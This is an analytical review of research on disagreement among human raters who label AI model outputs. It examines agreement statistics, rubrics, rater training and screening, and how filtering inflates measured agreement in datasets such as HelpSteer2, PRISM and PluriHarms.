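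These values are lower than the table's corrected figures for agreement between raters (0.44 to 0.55), but that doesn't show that raters got worse, because the measurements differ. The later raters could record ties and the strength of a preference, the kappas use quadratic weights, and most of the prompts were open-ended requests from real users. Filtering can also hide disagreement. HelpSteer2's public release leaves out samples on which raters disagreed strongly, and Zhang and colleagues put them back.

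A pair of answers counts as "diverging" if raters preferred different ones, unless every rater had only a slight preference or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Much of the disagreement elsewhere is milder. In an appendix to *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared a company's own highly educated, repeatedly trained raters with outside raters from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers, rating the first answer as better than, worse than or equal to the second. The groups gave the same judgement on 70% of pairs and opposite judgements on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter or so, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. When Yan and colleagues looked only at judgements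 that one answer was better, consistency rose to 77% and opposite judgements rose to 6.5%.

The outside raters' lack of training can't explain the whole 30% gap, because two trained raters would also disagree on some pairs, and the groups differed in education as well as training. Yan and colleagues also claim that AI raters did worse than people, based on GPT-4 agreeing with the in-house group only 64% of the time. This claim calls for similar caution, since they tested GPT-4 on 85 examples chosen mainly because the two human groups had disagreed about them. GPT-4 agreed with the outside group on just 44% of those examples, so it was closer to the trained raters on unusually hard cases.

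### What the answers differed in

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
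| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

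Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have more than one cause. The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which refers to database software, is an example of an unclear request. One answer was written as a server introducing itself and its strengths, while the other imitated the server's command line. The user could have wanted either. Another pair differed in length, with answers of 356 and 53 words to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The zeros for HelpSteer2 suggest that the mix of causes depends a lot on which prompts and models a project uses.

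Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes and perspectives, not mistakes by raters. Their evidence is weaker than the table makes it look, because they assigned the causes themselves and did not ask the raters for their reasons. The researchers also disagreed with each other fairly often, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for the full set of causes assigned to a pair.

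A more serious problem is that the percentages describe only disputed pairs. Answers to the same prompt often differ in length whether or not raters agree about them. If 40% of undisputed pairs also showed a marked difference in length, we could infer little about the cause of disagreement from finding one in 38% or 44% of disputed pairs. The list is good evidence of what raters could reasonably disagree over, but it can't establish how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste and how much from people wavering between two acceptable answers.

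The disagreement matters for training, whatever its cause. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when they were trained on every rater's label instead of the majority vote. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to satisfy one side of a dispute and ignore the other. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each answer were better at identifying diverging pairs.

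### The same raters in two formats

If raters have lasting tastes, the same two people should disagree over the same answers when asked again. An experiment by Dsouza and Kovatchev, in which 33 raters judged 720 pairs of answers in two formats, partly tests this. Half the pairs came from the "helpful" portion of a dataset published by Anthropic, and half from the "harmless" portion. The raters had an hour of training with examples of helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, but the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

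Weighted kappa was 0.48 when raters scored answers one at a time and 0.43 when they compared two. Comparisons had no advantage here, although earlier work had treated them as more reliable. When scoring single answers, two raters gave the same score on 36% of answers, were one point apart on another 36%, and differed by three or four points on about 10%. Removing the answers with those largest gaps raised kappa for single scores to 0.70, about the same as for comparisons after filtering.

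The two formats also produced mostly different disputes. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the overlap between the items disputed in each format on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (the same items), and got 0.25. If disputes had fallen at random, the overlap would have been roughly 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how one counts a disputed pair of single scores. Some pairs were therefore harder than others, but most disputed items were disputed in only one format.

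Because the same two people judged each pair both times, this is evidence that lasting differences of taste are not the main cause of the large disputes. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the change to the format. Scoring an answer alone may well draw attention to different qualities than comparing it with another. But nobody repeated the task in the same format, so the raters may just have been inconsistent. Combining the labels from both formats raised overall agreement only slightly, from an alpha of 0.44 for comparisons alone to 0.45.

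### One greeting, three scores

Exact repeats are the best way to detect inconsistency, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found some in the PRISM dataset. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four models' replies and rated each with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good because they wanted people's own views, an approach called descriptive labelling.

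One participant wrote "Hello" three times, received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the same accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for an outdoor treasure hunt) twice, and scored it 89 and 15.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings do not record a preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to answer without a settled opinion, and he called such answers non-attitudes. The researchers distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For instance, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed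 balanced one time and evasive the other.

They sorted 44 exact repeats with score gaps of at least 15 points into four groups:

- 25 non-attitudes (57%), such as the greeting.
- 14 constructed preferences (32%).
- 4 measurement artifacts (9%), such as a score of 47, and on another occasion 1, for a reply that merely repeated the user's question.
- 1 real but unsettled opinion (2%), about a model agreeing with a political statement.

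Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is tiny and contains only inconsistent ratings, so these percentages don't show how common each problem is. They also defined the groups and assigned the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes and cite this as support for their scheme. But they had already decided that people would have little preference about greetings, so the pattern mostly reflects how they sorted the cases.

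The greeting's scores may also have varied for more ordinary reasons. The rater may have moved the slider carelessly. PRISM participants also saw other replies on the same screen, so a plain greeting could have looked poor beside a warmer one and fine beside a broken one. The repeats show that the scores were unstable, but not what the rater was thinking.

### How often do raters contradict themselves?

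Ghafouri and colleagues report two very different rates of inconsistency within individual PRISM raters. Of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart, yet the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs, since a check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold but has 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. This is a simpler explanation than a few heavy users with unusually stable scores, which could in theory also produce such a gap.

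Judging by its size, that larger set probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four replies to an opening prompt make six pairs, for a maximum of about 48,000 pairs. Models sometimes failed to reply, which would bring the total down to somewhere near the set's 43,933. Neither paper confirms this, but if it is right, the 56.4% mainly reflects people scoring good replies above bad ones, as they were asked to do. The 19.9% is the safer figure, although even some of those near-identical exchanges contained slightly different replies.

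A similar problem affects their figure for PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts and found gaps of at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases (240 of 673). But they judged only three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt should score higher, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they considered correct.

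The three equivalent pairs are more convincing. On these, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average score for that pair also differed, at 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, so adding more raters would not have removed the effect of the wording.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

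Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points. Both numbers have problems, but if they are right, a developer's choice of raters could change what a model learns to refuse.

No prompt appears twice in PluriHarms, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation among the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. They classed raters with ratios above the median as inconsistent.

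This measure can penalise careful rating. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious prompts, so a person who scores a mild privacy question 10 and a serious one 90 is doing the job properly. Other things being equal, they will look less consistent than someone who scores both 90. The measure may therefore favour strict raters, which would help explain why "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score). Ghafouri and colleagues read this correlation as evidence that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But if the measure favours strictness, removing the "inconsistent" half mostly removes lenient people.

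The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. According to the appendix, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed another 11. The headline figure is probably the sum, 28 prompts or 18.7%, but no developer would apply both filters. The 13 points are the difference between the averages of the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

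Dropping half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, because PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts by design. A comparison with random halves would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not screen out inconsistent raters with a questionnaire about those traits.

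### Differences of value

Some disagreement reflects differences between raters, not just instability in their ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), raters were given two anchor examples, a question about the weather at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100, and used their own values for everything in between. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones.

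These effects were small. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much raters' traits could explain. People with the same background can also hold different values. But some of the differences between groups may come from how people use a 100-point scale. The study is good evidence that some disagreement is systematic, but not that all disagreement reflects different values.

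### What could a rubric fix?

Rubrics help least with disagreement caused by carelessness. A rater who gives a high score to an answer that only repeats the question probably didn't read the answer. A narrow criterion, such as whether the answer responds to the request, might help the rater notice the problem, but giving raters more time, repeating items and collecting extra votes are likely to help more.

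A rubric should help most when raters disagree because their instructions are unclear. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so giving them the same items again would not expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters concrete criteria with examples, asking for separate ratings on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and specifying which qualities should count for more. A rubric could also settle many of the disagreements about length and format that Zhang and colleagues list, provided the developer knows what it wants. It can't reveal what a user meant by a vague prompt, but it can include a rule to accept either reading or to prefer an answer that asks for clarification.

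When raters' opinions are unstable, whether more guidance helps depends on the item. A rule on how models should handle questions about public figures would give the Kanye West rater a firmer basis for judgment than that day's mood. For a greeting, more criteria would add work without adding information. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a simple choice between acceptable and unacceptable for such exchanges, and an "unsure" option for raters who have no view.

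Raters with different values can also give the same label when they follow a rubric. Suppose two raters disagree about whether a model should explain how to physically discipline a pet. If the guidelines require the model to refuse, both can mark the refusal as better, and their labels won't show that they still disagree. In this approach, called prescriptive labelling, raters apply a written standard instead of giving their own view.

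## How do rubrics, training and screening reduce disagreement?

The clearest evidence that written guidelines reduce disagreement comes from a hate speech experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021). Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met "the criteria for hate speech". A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

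| What raters received | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Question about their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Question about criteria, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of raters with the detailed guidelines disagreed about 6% of the time, compared with 26% to 28% in the other groups. The kappas can be compared across groups because the agreement expected by chance is roughly 67% to 72% in each.

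Asking raters about criteria made no difference when they had only a short definition of them. The control group disagreed about much the same posts as the raters who gave their own view, so its members probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own opinions.

Röttger and colleagues call the personal question descriptive labelling and the task with guidelines prescriptive labelling. Which is better depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs raters' own views, and disagreement is part of the result. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs raters to apply that policy even if they disagree with it. If its raters give different labels, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the company can fix either problem. Röttger and colleagues warn against not choosing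 between the two approaches, because the labels then neither measure raters' opinions nor follow a policy. InstructGPT's instructions arguably fell between the two, since OpenAI ranked the criteria but also asked raters to use their best judgement.

A kappa of 0.78 shows that raters complied with the guidelines, but not that the guidelines defined hate speech correctly. Guidelines with a different definition could have produced equally high agreement on different labels. The gain may also be smaller for AI outputs, because most rating of them is harder than making a yes/no decision about a short post. For example, raters may have to weigh accuracy against clarity across two long answers. The experiment tested the detailed guidelines as a whole, so it can't show which parts worked.

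### Splitting a judgement into parts

To give one overall score to a long answer, a rater has to find its faults, decide how serious each one is, and combine them into a number. If the rater only marks whether each part is acceptable, a formula can weight the faults and calculate the score.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating whether a summary is faithful to its source, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. For each summary, three raters scored the whole text, and three raters marked each clause as faithful or not, with the share of faithful clauses as the score. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters was 14.0 for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause-based scores.

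The spread fell most for the stories, from 18.5 to 6.8. But the whole-summary scores there came from an earlier study with different raters, so the method was not the only difference. For the biomedical summaries, the spread fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases.

Much of the gain probably comes from averaging. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and a rater has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one. The standard deviation of the rater's overall score is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) = 0.067, or 6.7 points out of 100. If the rater judged only half the clauses, the spread would rise by about 41% (a factor of √2). When Krishna and colleagues simulated this by using only half of the clause labels, the spread rose by 30% to 40%.

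Clause scoring doesn't seem to have given every summary nearly the same score, which would have made the small spread worthless. The researchers also correlated people's scores with automatic measures of quality, and correlations don't depend on how widely scores are spread. On the biomedical summaries, the average uncertainty in these correlations fell from 0.35 with whole-summary scores to 0.15 with clause scores. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

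Narrower questions can also help when raters look for rare problems. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules written for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, such as a ban on threatening statements. Raters judged 1,078 conversations against both the specific rules on harm and a general rule against harmful statements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for the general rule. The intervals are close but do not overlap. Part of the gap could reflect how often raters found a violation under each method, since alpha depends on how common each label is.

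Specific rules cover only the harms that someone anticipated. Of 566 conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, at least 19 contained harms that the specific rules didn't cover, mostly involving dangerous or false information. Raters who used only the specific rules could have agreed perfectly that those conversations were acceptable. A developer can keep the general question to find missing rules, even if its labels are less reliable.

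Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't guarantee that raters will agree on each part. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the initial collection, weighted kappa was highest for correctness (0.472) and helpfulness (0.465), even though helpfulness sounds the vaguest of the five. It was much lower for verbosity (0.342), complexity (0.293) and coherence (0.169).

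Low variation in scores probably explains much of the low kappa for coherence. The average coherence score in the final dataset was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets the same score. Complexity and verbosity ask raters to place an answer between two extremes, with no obvious point at which simple language becomes complex. Two of the five scores, helpfulness and correctness, also largely overlapped, with a correlation of 0.943 in the final data. The link may be real, since incorrect answers are rarely helpful, but raters may also have formed one impression of an answer and used it for both scores.

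### Score descriptions, examples and priorities

If a scale has only numbers, each rater has to decide what a 3 means. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe every score. For helpfulness, 4 means "extremely helpful" and fully in the spirit of the request, 3 means "mostly helpful", and 2 means partially helpful but missing the overall goal in some way. These descriptions rule out some extreme readings, but raters choosing between 3 and 4 still have to judge whether a response is "mostly" or "extremely" helpful.

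The correctness scale has a firmer boundary between 2 and 3, because an answer with any misleading or invented information can score at most 2. But the scale doesn't clearly cover an answer with no errors that omits half of what the user needs. That answer is too incomplete for a 3, yet a 2 is described as a mix of correct and incorrect information, so two careful raters could score it differently without breaking any rule.

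The firmer boundary did not visibly improve agreement, since correctness and helpfulness had almost the same kappa. This shows that detailed score descriptions weren't enough on their own, but it isn't a fair test of them, because one quality could be harder to rate than the other. Wang and colleagues later worked with the firm that supplied the raters to clarify difficult cases, such as whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns in a conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear.

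Examples can show where a boundary lies when a definition can't. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested examples and other rubric changes on AI graders rather than human ones. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 several versions of rubrics for student essays and for answers to detailed instructions, then compared the models' scores with scores people had already given under the original rubrics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of responses that both graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

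Across the study, adding examples and context usually raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on essays, but the results for Llama and for the instruction task were mixed. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement was 0.439 when it scored all the criteria in a single request and 0.452 when it scored each criterion in a separate request. Adding three examples and more context to the separate requests raised GPT-4o's agreement to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507.

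Examples in a rubric may need explanations to improve agreement. When Huynh and colleagues cut the 10 to 18 examples in the original overall essay rubrics to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on the two sets of essays whose examples came with explanations. It rose on the third set, whose examples had none. But the third set's rubric was also written for one particular essay task, which may explain the difference instead.

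Asking for many judgements at once was a bigger problem. On the instruction task, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.464 when it answered each yes/no question separately to 0.167 when it answered them together, because it said "yes" too often. People may also let one judgement influence the next, though this experiment doesn't show how strongly.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that complex rubrics tend to lower agreement. GPT-4o agreed least with people on the essays with the most complicated overall rubric, with a tau of 0.437 compared with 0.695 and 0.629 for two simpler rubrics. But the essays also differed between rubrics, and the people who scored them may have too. For the essays with the most complicated rubric, scoring single criteria improved agreement little unless the rubric also had examples and context.

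None of these results shows that edited rubrics make people agree more with each other, because only the models used the edited versions. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn, in which concrete examples made human raters who lacked relevant knowledge more accurate. But examples can also pass on their author's bias.

Even raters who agree on every criterion can disagree about which answer is better overall. Suppose two raters both give one answer 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and another answer 3 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the first answer wins when

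5w + 2(1 − w) > 3w + 5(1 − w), or w > 0.6

A rater who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 will choose the first answer, and one who gives it 0.5 will choose the second. A rule that sets how much more weight accuracy gets than clarity will resolve this disagreement, but more careful reading won't.

Huynh and colleagues compared overall essay scores with scores on single criteria without weighting the criteria. They counted one essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, a rule known as Pareto dominance. Under this rule, neither of the two answers above is better than the other. The rule requires no judgement about which criteria matter more, but it can't rank two essays when each is better on a different criterion.

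### Comparing answers or scoring them

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, raters agreed no better on comparisons than on single scores, even though comparisons should avoid disagreement over how to use a scale. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test. Raters scored two answers separately and then chose between them, using six options that ranged from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. Weighted kappa for the unfiltered choices was 0.489, hardly more than the initial 0.465 for helpfulness scores in the same project.

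Raters seem to agree less when their scores are converted into preferences. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues derived from gaps between HelpSteer2 scores had a kappa of 0.389. Subtracting one score from another removes a rater's general strictness but combines the errors in both scores. If the errors are independent and each has variance E, the gap has an error variance of 2E. The two kappas may not cover exactly the same labels, so the difference between 0.489 and 0.389 is only a rough guide to the effect of conversion.

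Comparisons also let raters separate answers that a five-point scale treats as equal. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had an overall preference for one answer. Chance accounts for part of this, because raters could not mark a tie. Three raters choosing at random between the two "slightly better" labels would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time. When a pair had four or five labels, the researchers kept only the three closest, which makes unanimity more likely.

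Agreement may also depend on the number of judgements in a comparison. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, had six trained raters choose the best of five summaries and found an average kappa of 0.59. The raters then used a new screen that let them highlight words and rank as many of the best summaries as they wanted, and agreement fell to 0.46. The screen and the task changed together, so it isn't clear which was responsible. Highlighting did not produce the improvement the researchers had hoped for, and one rater never used it.

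Krishna and colleagues also found no gain in agreement when they highlighted passages in the source to help raters check each clause of a summary. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 without highlights and 0.64 with automatic ones, while accuracy was almost the same (93% and 92%). The highlights sped up work on the first few clauses, but raters still had to read the source.

### From "helpfulness, 1 to 5" to five criteria

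The request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career can also get answers that differ in more than length. A short answer gives five general ideas in one sentence each. A long answer adds a specific first step to every idea, but it repeats itself, and one of its five ideas is to change jobs.

Five raters score the long answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. One gives it a 5 because the steps are specific. Another thinks just as highly of it but never gives a 5, so gives it a 4. The third gives it a 3 because it is repetitive, and the fourth gives it a 2 because a job change doesn't seem to be what the user wants. The last rater also gives it a 2, but for its condescending tone. Each rater has a different reason, but the form records only the scores.

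A developer could replace the scale with this hypothetical rubric:

| Criterion, yes or no | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives exactly five ideas | 2 | yes | yes |
| Every idea could renew the user's enthusiasm for their career; a new job in the same field counts | 2 | yes | yes |
| At least three ideas include a specific first step | 2 | no | yes |
| Makes no false factual claim | 3 | yes | yes |
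| Does not repeat itself | 1 | yes | no |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The rubric settles the second rater's dispute because raters answer yes or no, and a strict rater can't withhold a "yes" the way they would withhold a 5. It also settles the fourth rater's objection with an explicit rule about new jobs. The rule doesn't establish what this user meant, but all raters now interpret the request the same way.

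The developer now settles the dispute between the first and third raters by setting the points. All five raters can agree that the long answer is more specific and more repetitive, and the points determine which matters more. If the developer gave repetition 2 points and specific steps 1, the short answer would win by 9 to 8. The raters' yes/no labels would not change, so their measured agreement would be the same.

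Some disagreement moves to the boundaries of the criteria. Suppose only two ideas have a clear first step and a third says "talk to a colleague". One rater counts that step as specific and awards 2 points, while another awards none. On the old scale, the same doubt might have changed the score by one point or not at all. The developer could define a specific step as one that states what to do and when. This would settle the case but create some new boundary cases.

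The rubric has no criterion for tone, so the data no longer include the fifth rater's complaint. If the answer is condescending, the rubric has raised agreement by leaving out a fault. Adding a criterion for tone would restore the complaint, but raters would again have the difficulty of deciding what counts as condescending.

The total may also differ from the raters' overall judgment. In the instruction data that Huynh and colleagues used, the same three experts gave each answer an overall score and answered yes/no questions about its parts. Kendall's tau between the overall scores and the share of "yes" answers was only a little over 0.5. The calculation weighted every question equally, which the experts may not have done when scoring the whole answer.

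### Training and calibration

Guidelines can't reduce disagreement if raters forget or misread them. Many projects therefore hold calibration sessions, in which raters score the same samples, compare their scores with each other or with a reference, and discuss the differences. A rater may learn that they misread a rule, or the organisers may find that the rule was unclear and rewrite it. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with a researcher available to answer questions. They also recommend short tasks, because tired raters make more mistakes. They advise against defining every vague concept exhaustively, since rigid rules can override raters' ordinary understanding.

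Small teams can reach high agreement through discussion and trial labelling. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers classified the human values expressed in Anthropic's preference data. After several rounds of discussion and trial labelling, they independently labelled the same 200 items and reached an alpha of 0.85. But they reported no figure from before the discussions, so the gain is unknown. They were also sorting text into categories rather than judging its quality. Their discussions may also have produced shared understandings that were never written down, so an outside rater using the same document might agree with them much less.

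High agreement after discussion doesn't necessarily mean that raters are well calibrated. Gooding and colleagues note that in OpenAI's summary project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and that agreement reached 95% when people discussed the comparisons. Discussion may uncover errors that one person missed, but people may also give way to a confident colleague. Agreement on new items that raters haven't discussed is a better test of calibration, and Obi and colleagues measured this.

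Experience seems to help, though the evidence is slight. Agreement on Gooding and colleagues' new screen averaged 0.46 over all the work and 0.52 on the last 100 labels, still below the 0.59 on the old task, which the raters had practised for at least six months. Even there, kappas for individual pairs of raters ranged from 0.34 to 0.74, so some of the six raters still labelled differently despite long practice and daily contact with the same material.

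Training often includes a test, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Contractors for *HelpSteer* (2023), the forerunner of HelpSteer2, took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. HelpSteer2 reused most of this process, yet its initial kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. To estimate properly what training adds, a study would need to start a random half of the raters without it, as Röttger and colleagues did when they withheld the detailed guidelines from some groups.

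Training can also change how raters use a scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used raters from two firms. Scale AI's raters, who handled general, scientific and coding requests, mostly rated one answer "better" than the other. Translated's raters, who handled non-English requests, gave milder judgements. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements.

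This can't be the full explanation, because Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, and their judgements were mild. The researchers also suggest that the multilingual requests were easier because they came from an older collection, but the coding requests came from the same collection and received strong judgements.

Whatever its cause, a habit of strong judgements can raise kappa without bringing raters any closer together. Weighted kappa was 0.896 for the general requests and 0.857 for the multilingual ones. With quadratic weights,

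κ ≈ 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (2 × variance of the labels)

The standard deviation of the preferences was 2.04 for general requests and 1.70 for multilingual ones. With these values, the formula gives an average squared gap between 0.8 and 0.9 in both cases. The estimate is rough because the published standard deviations are for combined preferences, not individual labels. Still, it suggests that raters within each group disagreed with each other by about the same amount, and that the general requests got a higher kappa because their labels were more spread out.

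### Choosing the raters

Developers can also raise agreement by choosing who rates the responses. They can use a test with verifiable answers to remove people who don't read carefully or who lack the necessary knowledge. HelpSteer3-Preference required raters to have a relevant degree for scientific requests, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for requests in other languages. These requirements don't depend on which answers a person prefers.

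When a screening test includes matters of taste, hiring raters who agree with the researchers can raise agreement without selecting people who understand the task better. Suppose 80% of applicants prefer detailed answers, 20% prefer short ones, and nobody makes mistakes. On pairs of answers that differ only in length, two randomly chosen applicants will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the researchers prefer detail and hire only applicants who match them, agreement will rise to 100%. Researchers who prefer short answers could also reach 100% with the same test, but they would collect the opposite labels.

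Most real tests measure both competence and taste. An applicant who disagrees with the researchers may have missed a false claim, or may have noticed it and thought it mattered less. Asking applicants for their reasons would help distinguish the two, as would using test items whose answers can be looked up.

Passing such a test doesn't guarantee high agreement later. The InstructGPT raters who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other slightly less often than the second group, who had not taken it. The groups could have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, but it also gives no evidence that screening raised it much.

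Some screening happens after rating has begun. Scale AI removed labels from HelpSteer2 if it considered the rater untrustworthy or if the rater consistently disagreed with others. This will remove labels from people who click at random, but it may also remove those of a careful rater who has an unusual view or is the only one checking the facts.

### Discarding ratings

The HelpSteer projects publish agreement at several stages, which makes it possible to see how much comes from filtering. For HelpSteer2, the weighted kappas from Wang and colleagues rose as follows:

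| Quality | Kappa at the start | Rise after improvements | Rise after the final filter | Final kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | +0.241 | +0.085 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | +0.243 | +0.078 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | +0.218 | +0.041 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | +0.123 | +0.011 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | +0.194 | +0.012 | 0.548 |

The improvements before the final filter combined several changes. The researchers clarified difficult cases, and the vendor had at least two people review every label and removed raters it didn't trust. When three raters disagreed strongly about an answer, the project also collected two more ratings and kept the three that agreed most. The table can't show how much of the resulting rise in agreement came from the clearer guidance.

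The rise after the final filter is easier to interpret, because at that stage the researchers only removed data. They dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Kappa rose most for helpfulness and correctness, which were closely correlated. It rose about half as much for coherence, which was less correlated with helpfulness, and hardly at all for complexity and verbosity, which were only very weakly correlated with it. Selecting samples by their helpfulness scores would be expected to produce this pattern. The earlier stage raised agreement on all five qualities by 0.12 or more, so better guidance or the removal of careless raters probably contributed there.

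The project eventually discarded about half of the ratings it collected. The final kappa of 0.791 therefore applies only to the ratings it kept, and a developer who hired the same raters for a new project should expect lower agreement at first.

The preference labels are a cleaner example. Wang and colleagues initially measured a kappa of 0.489. They then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, another 22%, raised it to 0.878. Together, the two steps removed about three in ten pairs. The raters received no new instructions between these calculations and changed none of their labels.

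Keeping the most similar labels would raise agreement even if the labels were random. Suppose five raters choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three of them will always match, so keeping the three most similar labels gives perfect agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker on a scale with six options, but it can still hide a real disagreement. If five raters choose −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps 2, 2 and 3. The dataset then records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five raters preferred the first.

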